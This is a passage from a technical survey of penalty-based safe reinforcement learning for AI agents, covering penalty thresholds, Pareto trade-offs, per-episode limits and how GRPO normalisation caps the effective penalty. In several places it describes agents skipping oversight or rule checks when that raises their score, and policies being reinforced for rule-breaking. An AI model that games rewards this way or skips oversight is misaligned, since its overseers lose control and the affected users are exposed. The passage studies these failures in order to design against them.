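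Judging by the table, improving the best safe policy can also lower the violation rate, with fewer drawbacks than raising λ. If better tools or instructions raise that policy's success rate from 70% to 97%, the same penalty guarantees an upper limit on the violation rate that is ten times lower, because an unsafe policy can then succeed more often by at most 3 percentage points instead of 30.

### Thresholds for robots and other controlled systems

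Researchers have proved several results on how large a penalty is sufficient for systems that act over many steps. The main complication is that an agent may collect reward for some time between a mistake and the violation it leads to.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with a car that is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent a collision. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable and assumes that a violation follows within H steps of entering one. The agent earns between r_min and r_max at each step before the violation, and −C at every step from the violation onwards. A discount factor γ below 1 makes each later step count for less.

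An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, so its total is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe choice is better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the penalty C must exceed about 193, because discounting reduces a penalty 50 steps away to about half a percent of its size. If the violation follows within 10 steps, a penalty of about 1.9 is enough. With γ = 0.99 and H = 50, the threshold is about 0.65.

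The value of 193 isn't directly comparable with λ, because the agent loses C at every step after the violation. Discounted to the moment of the violation, these losses total about 1,930, on a scale where the largest possible total reward is 10. The penalised score S deducts λ in full no matter when the violation occurs, so the delay alone doesn't raise the threshold unless the designer trains the agent with discounted rewards.

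The proof needs no separate margin because the environment is deterministic. An unsafe action always leads to a violation, so there are no small risks to consider. Thomas and colleagues' practical algorithm calculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far and updates it during training. On simulated robots, it achieved competitive rewards with fewer violations than the methods they compared it with.

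Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, charge the penalty once, when the system fails, which is closer to the violation flag. They also assume deterministic behaviour, bounded reward and a limit T on the time between leaving the recoverable states and failing. They prove that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal controller is safe and also earns the most reward that a safe controller can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change this. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst recoverable state is worth nothing, their threshold simplifies to

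p* = [(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + 1/γ]/γᵀ

For γ = 0.9 and T = 50 this is about 2,147, close to the total of 1,930 from Thomas and colleagues' penalties. The threshold grows exponentially with T, so a short-sighted agent that can fail slowly needs a very large penalty. Massiani and colleagues note that designers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty because it depends on how the system behaves, but the formula still shows which changes would raise or lower it.

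Their proof assumes that the system earns no further reward after it fails, but an LLM agent that breaks a rule usually carries on with the task and can still earn the full reward. They note that the theorem still holds in such cases if the threshold is raised to cover whatever the system can earn after failing.

### When actions have uncertain effects

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) consider settings where chance can lead even the best agent into an unsafe state. They therefore call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of reaching such a state, and they look for the smallest penalty that guarantees a safe policy for any task reward within given limits.

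The paper's example is a chain of four states. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, which is in the other direction. It loses 1 point for every step. If the step into the unsafe state also takes away only 1 point, the agent scores −1 by going there and −2 by going to the goal, so it prefers the unsafe state. If that step takes away more than 2 points, the goal is the better choice.

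Their general formula for the penalty is

(r_max − r_min) · D/C

unless the largest ordinary cost per step is higher still, in which case that cost is the threshold. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, taken over all starting states and policies. C stands here for controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. In the chain the rewards differ by 1, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives 2, as it should.

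This has the same form as the basic bound. The numerator is an upper limit on the total reward an agent can gain by being unsafe, and C replaces η. If the agent's actions become less reliable, C shrinks and the threshold rises. Suppose each action in the starting state has a 0.4 probability of producing the opposite effect, and the step from the middle state to the goal has the same probability of failing. Controllability, C, then falls to 0.2 and the formula gives a threshold of 10.

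The formula from Nangue Tasse and colleagues is better read as giving a sufficient penalty, though they present it as the exact threshold. Comparing the two policies directly in this noisier chain gives a threshold of only about 2.7. In their own experiment, a smaller penalty, without the factor D, was also enough when the actions were close to random.

Calculating D and C requires knowing every policy, so in practice their agent estimates the penalty as it learns, from the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates. This estimate leaves out C, so it is exact only when actions have deterministic effects. They also found that an excessive penalty lengthens training, so a designer can't just choose an enormous number to be safe.

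### Agents that can ask for oversight

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, state the margin explicitly. In their model, an AI agent decides at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human decides whether to trust it or oversee it. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts λ for an unsafe action and small costs for asking and overseeing. If every unsafe pair of policies leads to a violation with probability at least η, they claim that the best pair is safe whenever

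λ > (c_ask + c_over)/[(1 − γ)η]

The numerator is the most the pair can save per step by avoiding oversight, and dividing by 1 − γ sums these savings over time.

The printed proof has a gap, because it counts each violation at full value although the model discounts later steps. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 adds a penalty of only about 37% of λ. If the first violation of any unsafe pair comes no later than step T, dividing the threshold by γᵀ repairs the proof. The paper also states that exact safety requires a margin when policies are random, but exact safety holds without one in the haste example with proportional risk.

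In Overman and Bayati's grid-world experiment, both costs were 0.1, γ was 0.99 and λ was 50. Ignoring a small extra cost per step, the formula gives a threshold of 20/η, so λ = 50 is large enough only if every unsafe pair violates at least 40% of the time. Policies that choose actions at random can violate far less often, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment. Violations still fell from about 15% to zero. Overman and Bayati measured this in batches of 50 runs where each player took its most probable action, which removes the small probabilities that can put an unsafe pair below the 40% minimum.

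They also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on tool-use tasks, one as the agent and one as the overseer. A language model had converted the tasks into simplified scenarios, where acting without oversight at a risky step causes a violation roughly 70% to 95% of the time. A fixed penalty works for risks this high. With a penalty of 18, the lowest they used, acting alone at a 70% risk loses 12.6 points on average, while asking and overseeing together lose 6. If the risk were 10%, acting alone would lose only 1.8 points on average, so skipping oversight would score better.

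### A fixed penalty for language-model training

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply a fixed penalty to chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. A separate cost model scores how harmful each response is. The objective is

E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − d, 0)

where r is the reward, c the harmfulness score and d the highest acceptable average. The penalty applies only to the excess over d.

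They prove that the optimal policy exceeds d by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε. This is the violation-rate bound with the violation rate replaced by the excess and R_safe replaced by zero. Their theorem allows rewards between −R_max and R_max, but they assume in the proof that the best acceptable policy has a reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, the penalty must be twice as large, because the gap between two rewards can be as large as 2R_max.

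Pandit and colleagues trained with λ = 20, which they chose by trying several values. Their algorithm doesn't use R_max. A penalty of 20 would limit the excess to 0.05 if the reward lay between 0 and 1, or to 0.5 if the reward could reach 10. The theorem therefore shows that a sufficient λ exists, but not that 20 is sufficient.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "certifiable" suggests. It limits the average score from the cost model, so some responses can be very harmful if enough others are harmless. The cost model also makes mistakes. In one test it classified 898 of the new model's responses as safe, but human experts found 56 of those unsafe. The guarantee covers only the prompts used in training. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of attempts to elicit harmful answers, human evaluators judged 17 of the model's responses unsafe. That is still far fewer than the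 86 from Safe-RLHF, the earlier method that the new one was meant to improve on, although part of the gain came from the better cost model.

The same bound works better for choosing among finished responses, because it holds for each choice and not only on average. Pandit and colleagues also let the model write several answers to a prompt and pick the one with the highest reward after the penalty. If at least one candidate is within the limit and rewards are not negative, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε when λ ≥ R_max/ε. With a violation flag, any λ above 1 selects a clean attempt whenever there is one. An agent could use this only where it can make several attempts without real consequences, because choosing the clean attempt afterwards doesn't undo a refund paid during another attempt.

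### Rewards without a limit

All these results require a bounded reward. Without a bound, the objection in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* is correct. The thesis compares it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every customer ticket it closes, with no limit per episode, and loses 50 points if it breaks a rule. If skipping the checks lets it close 60 more tickets, it gains 10 points overall. At λ = 1,000, it needs just over 1,000 extra tickets for a net gain. However large the penalty, breaking the rule increases the agent's total score if the episode is long enough.

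The designer can solve this by capping the reward. If the score counts at most 20 tickets per episode, a violation can gain at most 20 points, so a penalty of 50 outweighs the gain. In general, replacing R with the smaller of R and a cap M makes both bounds hold again, with M in place of R_max and R_safe measured on the capped reward.

The drawback of a cap is that the agent gains nothing from the 21st ticket. The designer could instead use a score that keeps rising but never reaches 1, such as R/(1 + R). Every ticket still counts, but the first adds 0.5 and the twentieth only about 0.002, so the optimiser gains little by pursuing large workloads. Either change also alters how the agent weighs a steady result against a gamble, even when no rule is involved.

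A cap limits only what the agent can gain from a violation. If the agent can take arbitrarily small risks, the cap doesn't restore the margin, and the designer can rely only on the limit on the violation rate. Thomas and colleagues raise the penalty whenever the agent finds a larger reward. This avoids choosing a cap in advance, but the penalty is too small until the agent has found that reward.

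### Why safe behaviour may be useless

The sufficient penalty guarantees that the optimal policy is the best of the safe ones, but that policy may still be poor. The guarantee holds even if the policy is the refund agent that declines almost everything. The proof guarantees only that the task reward is at least R_safe, which may be close to zero.

The task reward is also the only part of the score that distinguishes one safe policy from another. Without it, an agent that does nothing scores as well as one that does everything correctly. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run.

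Pandit and colleagues saw a milder version of this at λ = 30. All the responses they plotted fell on the safe side of the limit, but many had low rewards, including harmless answers that could have been useful. This is consistent with Massiani and colleagues' result that larger penalties leave the optimum unchanged, since that result concerns a perfect optimiser. *CSPO* notes that when training on samples, large coefficients can make training noisier and the resulting policies too cautious.

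Guaranteeing usefulness requires an assumption about the safe alternatives. Overman and Bayati prove such a guarantee separately from their safety result, assuming that whenever the overseer replaces the agent's action, the safe replacement loses at most ε in expected future reward. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10 points for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If the overseer can only shut the agent down, the bound holds only where shutting down is nearly as good as continuing. No value of λ can make that true, because it depends on what the agent can do without breaking the rule.

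## What a weighted sum cannot express

Changing λ changes which policy scores best, but some policies don't score best at any λ, even when they offer the trade-off a designer wants. Suppose a prompt search produces three more policies for the refund desk (the numbers are again invented).

| Policy | Success rate | Violation rate | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
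| Cautious | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The middle policy outscores the cautious one only if λ is below 1, and it outscores the bold one only if λ is above 3, so no value of λ selects it. Yet it is the best of the three for a designer who wants the most success with a violation rate of at most 10%. As λ rises past 2, the choice switches from the bold policy to the cautious one, and the violation rate drops from 20% to 0. At λ = 1.9 the bold policy leads by 0.02, which is less than the sampling error of a test on 500 tasks, so near the switch sampling error can determine which of these two policies is chosen.

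### The convex hull

A plot with violation rate on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis shows why the middle policy loses. The cautious policy is on the left edge at a success rate of 0.50, and the bold one is further right at 0.90. The straight line between them passes through 0.70 at a violation rate of 10%, where the middle policy reaches only 0.60. The convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points, is a triangle here, and that line is its upper edge.

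Points with the same score S lie on a line with slope λ, because R = S + λv. Maximising the score means sliding this line up, with its slope fixed, to the last position where it still touches the triangle. If λ is below 2, the line touches the triangle there only at the bold policy, and if λ is above 2, only at the cautious policy. If λ is exactly 2, it touches the whole upper edge. No value of λ makes the middle policy optimal. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the same geometric picture for any number of objectives.

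The middle policy is still Pareto optimal among the three, because neither of the others is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front, and maximising a weighted sum can miss those that lie where the front curves inward. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) raises this problem for language-model agents that call tools.

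### Tossing a coin between two policies

The standard reply is that the designer can beat the middle policy by tossing a coin before each episode and running the cautious policy on heads and the bold one on tails. This mixture has a success rate of 0.70, which is 10 percentage points higher than the middle policy's, and the same violation rate of 0.10. A biased coin reaches any other point on the upper edge. Once the designer allows such mixtures, the front has no hollows and the middle policy is no longer Pareto optimal.

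This holds generally for Markov decision processes, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) explains that, with two objectives, the front consists of straight lines joining neighbouring deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a designer with K objectives never needs to mix more than K deterministic policies, provided that improving any objective always counts in a policy's favour. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) adds that trying every set of weights finds all the Pareto-optimal policies if policies may randomise, but can miss some otherwise.

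The optimiser won't necessarily find the mixture, though. At λ = 2 the coin toss scores 0.50, the same as the cautious and bold policies, so maximising the score doesn't favour it. Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that, in constrained problems generally, the policy that solves the problem may tie with others that don't, even with the ideal weight. The designer has to find the cautious and bold policies and build the mixture separately. Reinforcement learning may not make the mixture available either. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that in language-model training, the relation between the model's parameters and its objectives is far from convex, so hollows can remain among the policies that training can reach.

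A designer who cares about each episode may or may not accept the coin toss, depending on what they object to. Before the toss, every episode has a 10% risk of a violation, as under the middle policy. After it, half of the episodes have a 20% risk and half have none. A designer who only counts violating episodes would see no difference, but one who thinks the agent's chosen procedure should never carry a risk above 10% would object. The mixture could also contain worse episodes than the middle policy produces, for instance if the bold policy breaks several rules at a time and the middle one never breaks more than one.

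Szepesvári thinks that in many applications randomising is "too hard to sell", because a company would have to explain why a die decided how it treated a customer. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) also notes that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and that the front may then have hollows. But ruling out randomisation lowers success by 10 percentage points in the refund example, and Szepesvári shows that the loss can be as large as the whole gap between the best and worst policies. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is at least as hard as the classic hard problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

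### Averages and single episodes

The coin toss meets a 10% limit by balancing risky episodes against safe ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that any limit on an average cost allows this, so the best policy under such a limit may combine rare catastrophes with far too much caution. They trained an agent to drive a simulated car under a limit on its average cost per episode. The average was slightly below the limit, but single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes by more than double. When they instead penalised only the cost above the limit in each episode, the excess almost disappeared and the agent lost relatively little reward.

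The two versions differ in when they apply a utility function, which assigns a value to a combination of task reward R and number of violations N. A designer can apply it after averaging over episodes or before:

utility of the average: u(E[R], E[N])

average of the utility: E[u(R, N)]

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the examples of a video-editing company and a medical patient. The company's servers process many videos a day, so it cares about average power use and average delay. The patient goes through the treatment once and gets only one outcome, so an average of the possible outcomes is little use to them. They care about how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is.

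*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme example in which one policy has better averages than another on both objectives but yields zero utility in every episode. This can happen when each objective is worthless without the other and the policy achieves only one of them per episode.

With a weighted sum, averaging the episode scores gives the same result as scoring the averages, because E[R − λN] = E[R] − λE[N]. No choice of λ can therefore specify whether the designer cares about violations within each episode or only about their average. Suppose one refund policy breaks a minor rule once in every episode, and another breaks it ten times in one episode out of ten and never in the rest. Both average one violation per episode, so if they succeed equally often, they get the same average score at every λ. A designer who can tolerate one minor violation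 per episode, but not ten, would choose the first policy.

The scoring code turns each episode's violation count into a flag of 0 or 1 before averaging. But the second policy scores better on this flag, because its violation rate is 10% rather than 100%. The flag would match the designer's tolerance only if it switched to 1 at an episode's second violation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses the opposite order in its fixed penalty for chat models, averaging the harmfulness c before comparing it with the limit d. Using E[max(c − d, 0)] instead would penalise the excess in each response.

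A designer may need limits over several timescales at once. Mertens and colleagues use the example of workers who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day can harm a worker, and so can the total over a month or a small exposure that continues for years. They show that limiting one kind of exposure leads to a different work schedule from limiting another, and argue that current methods don't handle all of them together.

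### A study of per-episode limits

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested the difference in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and explores. In the "No Killing" task, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants for food instead. Without a penalty, it killed at least one of these animals in 95% of episodes and averaged a return of 37.1 points.

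They trained one agent to maximise the average of a utility with a budget of one kill per episode:

u = σ(12(1.5 − N)) · R − N

Here R is the game score and σ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for up to one kill and close to 0 from the second. An episode with a game score of 35 is worth about 34 with one kill and about −2 with two. At each step, the agent's reward was the change in the utility of its running totals. It could observe these totals because the best action depends on whether it has already used its one allowed kill.

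Singh and colleagues compared this agent with two others that earned similar returns. One had a fixed penalty weight, and the other's weight was a learned multiplier, which rises while average violations exceed a limit and falls when they drop below it.

| Training objective | Return | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with two or more | Average kills in worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
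| Per-episode utility | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Learned multiplier | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed-weight agent killed two animals in 12.1% of episodes and three or more in 1.7%, while the agent with the per-episode utility killed two in 0.4% and never killed more. Singh and colleagues also gave a fixed-weight agent the running totals that the per-episode agent observes. Its worst episodes barely improved, so the extra information doesn't explain the difference.

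The contrast with the fixed weight probably overstates the effect of judging each episode separately, because the fixed-weight agent also killed more often on average. Its penalty was about 1 point per kill, too small to deter it when a kill earned about 2.5 points. Another fixed weight reduced the worst tenth to 1.18 kills, but it also lowered the return to 32.9. The learned multiplier is a fairer comparison because its average violation rate nearly matched that of the per-episode agent, and the difference there is only 0.4% against 1.3%. The gap was wider on a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. The per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes and the learned multiplier in 55%, although one training run on that task collapsed. All the results come from a single game, with three training runs per setting.

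The per-episode agent still killed an animal in more than half of its episodes, since its budget allowed one. With a budget of zero, the two ways of applying the limit are equivalent, because a count can't be negative and so its average is zero only if every episode has no kills. Consistent with this, a fixed penalty of 10 points per kill, four times what a kill was worth, reduced the share of episodes with a kill to 1%, and the per-episode utility with a zero budget reduced it to almost nothing. Strict compliance lowered every method's return by between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or roughly 16%, so the loss comes from not killing in this game, and the per-episode objective did not add to it.

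### Strict priority and the continuity axiom

A designer who wants the agent never to break a rule gives that rule strict priority over reward. Of any two policies, the one with the lower violation rate is better, and task reward matters only if the rates are equal. This ordering is called lexicographic because words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letters only when their first letters match.

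Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward, and work out which goals fit. They build on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. Maximising the expected value of one number can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

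- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

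Strict priority breaks the last one. Suppose a clean success (A) scores 1, a clean failure (B) scores 0 and a violating failure (C) scores −λ. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has the same expected score as B when p = λ/(1 + λ), which is also the threshold for answering a question when a wrong answer loses λ points. Every finite λ has such a break-even point.

Under strict priority there is no break-even point. The gamble is worse than the clean failure for any p below 1, because it carries some risk of a violation, and better only when p is exactly 1, because it is then a certain clean success. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove a general version of this result for any outcome so bad that no safe alternative is worse than a small chance of it.

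No finite penalty can therefore represent strict priority when risks can be arbitrarily small. For any finite λ, a gamble with a risk below 1/(1 + λ) outscores the clean failure. A large enough λ does select the right policy if the risk of every unsafe policy is above some fixed minimum greater than zero. An infinite λ doesn't work either, because every policy with any risk would score minus infinity, and the score couldn't distinguish a risk of 0.001% from one of 50%.

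Comparing options on two numbers in order can give safety strict priority, which a weighted sum cannot. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity can be represented by a list of utilities, where later entries only break ties in earlier ones. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that when there is a single kind of unsafe outcome, the list needs only two entries: the probability of staying safe, then the expected utility. Training algorithms for such orderings exist, but they are harder to use than ordinary reinforcement learning.

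A limit on the violation rate is a different goal from strict priority, and Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can break independence as well as continuity. In the refund example, a 10% limit makes the cautious policy better than the bold one, which exceeds the limit. But if each is mixed half and half with the cautious policy, the preference reverses. The bold mixture has 70% success and a violation rate of 10%, which is within the limit, while the cautious mixture still has 50% success. The right way to treat one customer therefore depends on how the agent treats the others, because it may skip a check for this customer only if it takes no risks elsewhere.

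### Is a large finite penalty close enough?

A designer may not need strict priority. With λ = 999,999, the break-even risk in the example above is one in a million, which many people would consider close enough to never. Strict priority also has consequences that few designers would accept. It ranks a policy with 5% success and a violation rate of 0.0010% above one with 90% success and a rate of 0.0011%. Two language-model policies will almost never have exactly the same violation rate, so task reward would hardly ever affect which one ranks higher. Shakerinava and colleagues say that goals which allow no trade-off may be less common in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

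Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives only if the goal is a weighted sum, which excludes strict priority except in trivial cases. But they also show that for any deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. A designer who only needs the best policy to rank first can therefore use a single reward.

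Skalse and Abate think the full ranking matters more, because optimisers seldom find the best policy and have to choose between imperfect ones. Prompt search makes such a choice in every round, and even at a large λ it can replace a prompt that never breaks the rule with one that rarely breaks it. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer could lose, at worst, by approximating such a goal with a single reward. The limit on the violation rate derived earlier partly answers this, but only for the policy with the best score.

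The approximation also depends on the environment. Suppose the designer measures every shortcut on the refund desk and finds that λ = 1,000 makes all of them unprofitable. A new payment tool then creates a shortcut that adds 20 percentage points to the success rate and 0.01 percentage points to the violation rate. This shortcut raises the score at any λ below 2,000, so at λ = 1,000 the agent gains by occasionally breaking the rule. Strict priority would reject the shortcut without any adjustment. A large penalty can be close enough for the tools the designer has tested, but the designer needs to check it again whenever the tools change.

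## How group-relative training changes the effective penalty

The break-even values and thresholds for λ assume an optimiser that ranks policies by their average score. GRPO does this only approximately, because its advantage, Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean) / std, divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on λ. This division can greatly increase the effect of a small penalty and greatly reduce that of a large one.

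### When λ cancels

Suppose every attempt in a group earns the same task reward R, and a share v of the attempts break a rule. The mean score is R − λv and the standard deviation is λ√(v(1 − v)), so

Aᵢ = −λ(Vᵢ − v) / (λ√(v(1 − v))) = (v − Vᵢ) / √(v(1 − v))

and λ has dropped out. If eight refund attempts all succeed and two of them skip the eligibility check, those two get −1.73 and the other six get 0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 1,000. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the cancellation fails only when λ is about as small as that constant.)

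In a group with only two different scores, λ matters only through which score is higher. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the advantages in such a group depend on the sign of the difference between the scores, not its size. If half the attempts fail without a violation and half succeed with one, the scores are 0 and 1 − λ. The violating attempts get an advantage of +1 at λ = 0.99 and −1 at λ = 1.01. Bonuses can cancel in the same way. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a case where every correct answer in a group earns the same extra reward, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

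Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation in LLM agents, using a bonus instead of a penalty. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulator and earned a small bonus for getting better at predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was the main difference between their rewards. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages in such groups were about the same size each time. In all three runs, the trained agents predicted almost perfectly but completed at most 1% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for agents trained without the bonus. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the completion rate back to 51.6%. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, but the collapse recurred across three model sizes. A small penalty for a minor rule could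 have the same influence on tasks where the agent nearly always fails.

If no attempt in a group breaks a rule, the advantages are the same as with λ = 0. If every attempt breaks a rule, subtracting the mean removes the penalty. The penalty therefore affects the update only when a group has both clean and violating attempts. At a violation rate of 1%, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a violation, and at 0.1%, 0.8% do.

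### A group of four

When attempts differ in both task reward and violations, λ does affect the advantages. For example, a group might contain two clean successes, one clean failure and one violating success. At λ = 1, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At λ = 10, they are 1, 1, 0 and −9, with a mean of −1.75 and a standard deviation of about 4.21. The table gives the advantages for these two penalties and three others.

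| Attempt | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success (each of two) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Clean failure | −1.51 | −1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Violating success | −0.30 | −1 | −1.63 | −1.72 | −1.73 |

Above λ = 3, the update reinforces the clean failed attempt, because the violation has pulled the group mean below zero. This would happen even without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and it is consistent with the score, which rates failing cleanly well above breaking the rule at these penalties. The division causes a separate problem by shrinking the gap between a clean success and a clean failure as the penalty grows. That gap would otherwise stay at 1 point, but it falls from 2 at λ = 1 to 0.24 at λ = 10 and 0.02 at λ = 100.

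Meanwhile, raising λ from 3 to 100 lowers the violating attempt's advantage only from −1.63 to −1.73, so the larger penalty mainly makes the agent learn less from this group about doing the task. This may contribute to the inaction that large penalties sometimes produce in experiments.

### A ceiling on the penalty

In a group of G attempts, a single violating attempt cannot have an advantage below −√(G − 1). The limit is −1.73 for four attempts, −2.65 for eight and −3.87 for sixteen. Because of this limit, GRPO can favour one policy over another that scores far higher.

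Suppose a careful refund agent succeeds in 80% of episodes and never breaks a rule, while a hurried one always succeeds but breaks a rule in 5% of episodes. The careful agent has the better average score whenever λ exceeds 0.20/0.05 = 4. Now suppose that one attempt in a group of eight is hurried and the other seven are careful. If the hurried attempt stays clean, its advantage averages about 0.42, since most of the others succeed as well. If it breaks a rule, its advantage is −2.65 at worst. Its average advantage is therefore at least

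0.95 × 0.42 − 0.05 × 2.65 ≈ 0.27

This is positive, so the update makes hurrying more common, even at λ = 1,000. The update still reinforces hurrying once it is the norm, because a careful attempt among seven hurried ones has a negative average advantage. The calculation leaves out clipping and the term that keeps the policy close to the reference model, but neither restores the missing part of the penalty.

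At λ = 1,000, the bound derived earlier would limit the policy with the best average score to violations in 0.02% of episodes. GRPO instead pushes this agent towards 5%. The bound still holds, but GRPO no longer optimises for the policy it describes. Larger groups raise the ceiling on the effective penalty, but only with the square root of their size.

### The shared denominator

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse this problem for scores with learned multipliers, where λ changes during training. They write the advantage in terms of separately normalised signals. Let Z_R be the task reward minus its group mean, divided by its standard deviation σ_R, and let Z_C be the same for a cost C, such as the violation flag. With σ_S for the standard deviation of the combined score, the advantage is

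A = (σ_R/σ_S) · Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) · Z_C

The effective weight on the normalised cost is thus λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ. Since σ_S depends on λ, changing the penalty also changes the weight on the task reward. In the group of four, raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the effective weight on violations only from 0.87 to 1.03, but cuts the weight on task reward from 0.87 to 0.10. With several rules, raising the penalty for one also changes the effective weights of the others. Girgis and colleagues derive the size of this side effect, which depends on how strongly the cost covaries with the combined score.

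The shared denominator divides everything in a group equally, so it can't change the balance between task and rule within that group. The balance shifts when the optimiser adds up the updates from many groups. At λ = 10, success and failure are 0.24 apart in the group of four, but 2.31 apart in a group with three clean successes and one clean failure, so the second group has almost ten times as much influence on what the agent learns about the task.

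Girgis and colleagues propose normalising the reward and each cost separately before combining them with the chosen weights. They compared this with combining first and then normalising, using a simulated 10 × 10 grid. The agent had to reach a goal while keeping its battery charged and avoiding lava, which covered a fifth of the squares. The learned multipliers were meant to hold each kind of violation to 1%. When the reward and costs were combined first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the multipliers. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards the permitted 1%, training was more stable across five runs, and the agent reached the goal more often.

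In tests with fixed weights and combined rewards, a lava weight of only 0.01 already brought lava visits close to their minimum, and raising it further changed little. With separate normalisation, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose. The cancellation of λ probably explains much of the difference, because in any group where all attempts reach the goal, or all miss it, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1. The combined version produced fewer violations in this experiment, which suits a designer who wants none at all, but it doesn't let the designer control the trade-off.

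On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, a constraint instead became weaker when the rewards were combined first. The models earned reward for short answers, while correctness, format and giving a whole number were constraints with learned multipliers, so the violation here is a wrong answer.

| Model size | Correct, rewards combined first | Correct, normalised separately | Average length, combined first | Average length, normalised separately |
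|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 247 | 293 |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 335 | 350 |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 120 | 257 |

With combined rewards, the largest model's answers were less than half as long as with separate normalisation, and more than twice as many were wrong. The effective-weight formula could explain both this result and the one in the grid, because a signal has more influence when it varies widely within a group. Answer length may vary a lot even when nearly all the answers are correct, while in the grid, violations may be the only thing that varies within many groups. Separate normalisation also did better than combined rewards on a driving benchmark.

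### How GDPO keeps reward combinations apart

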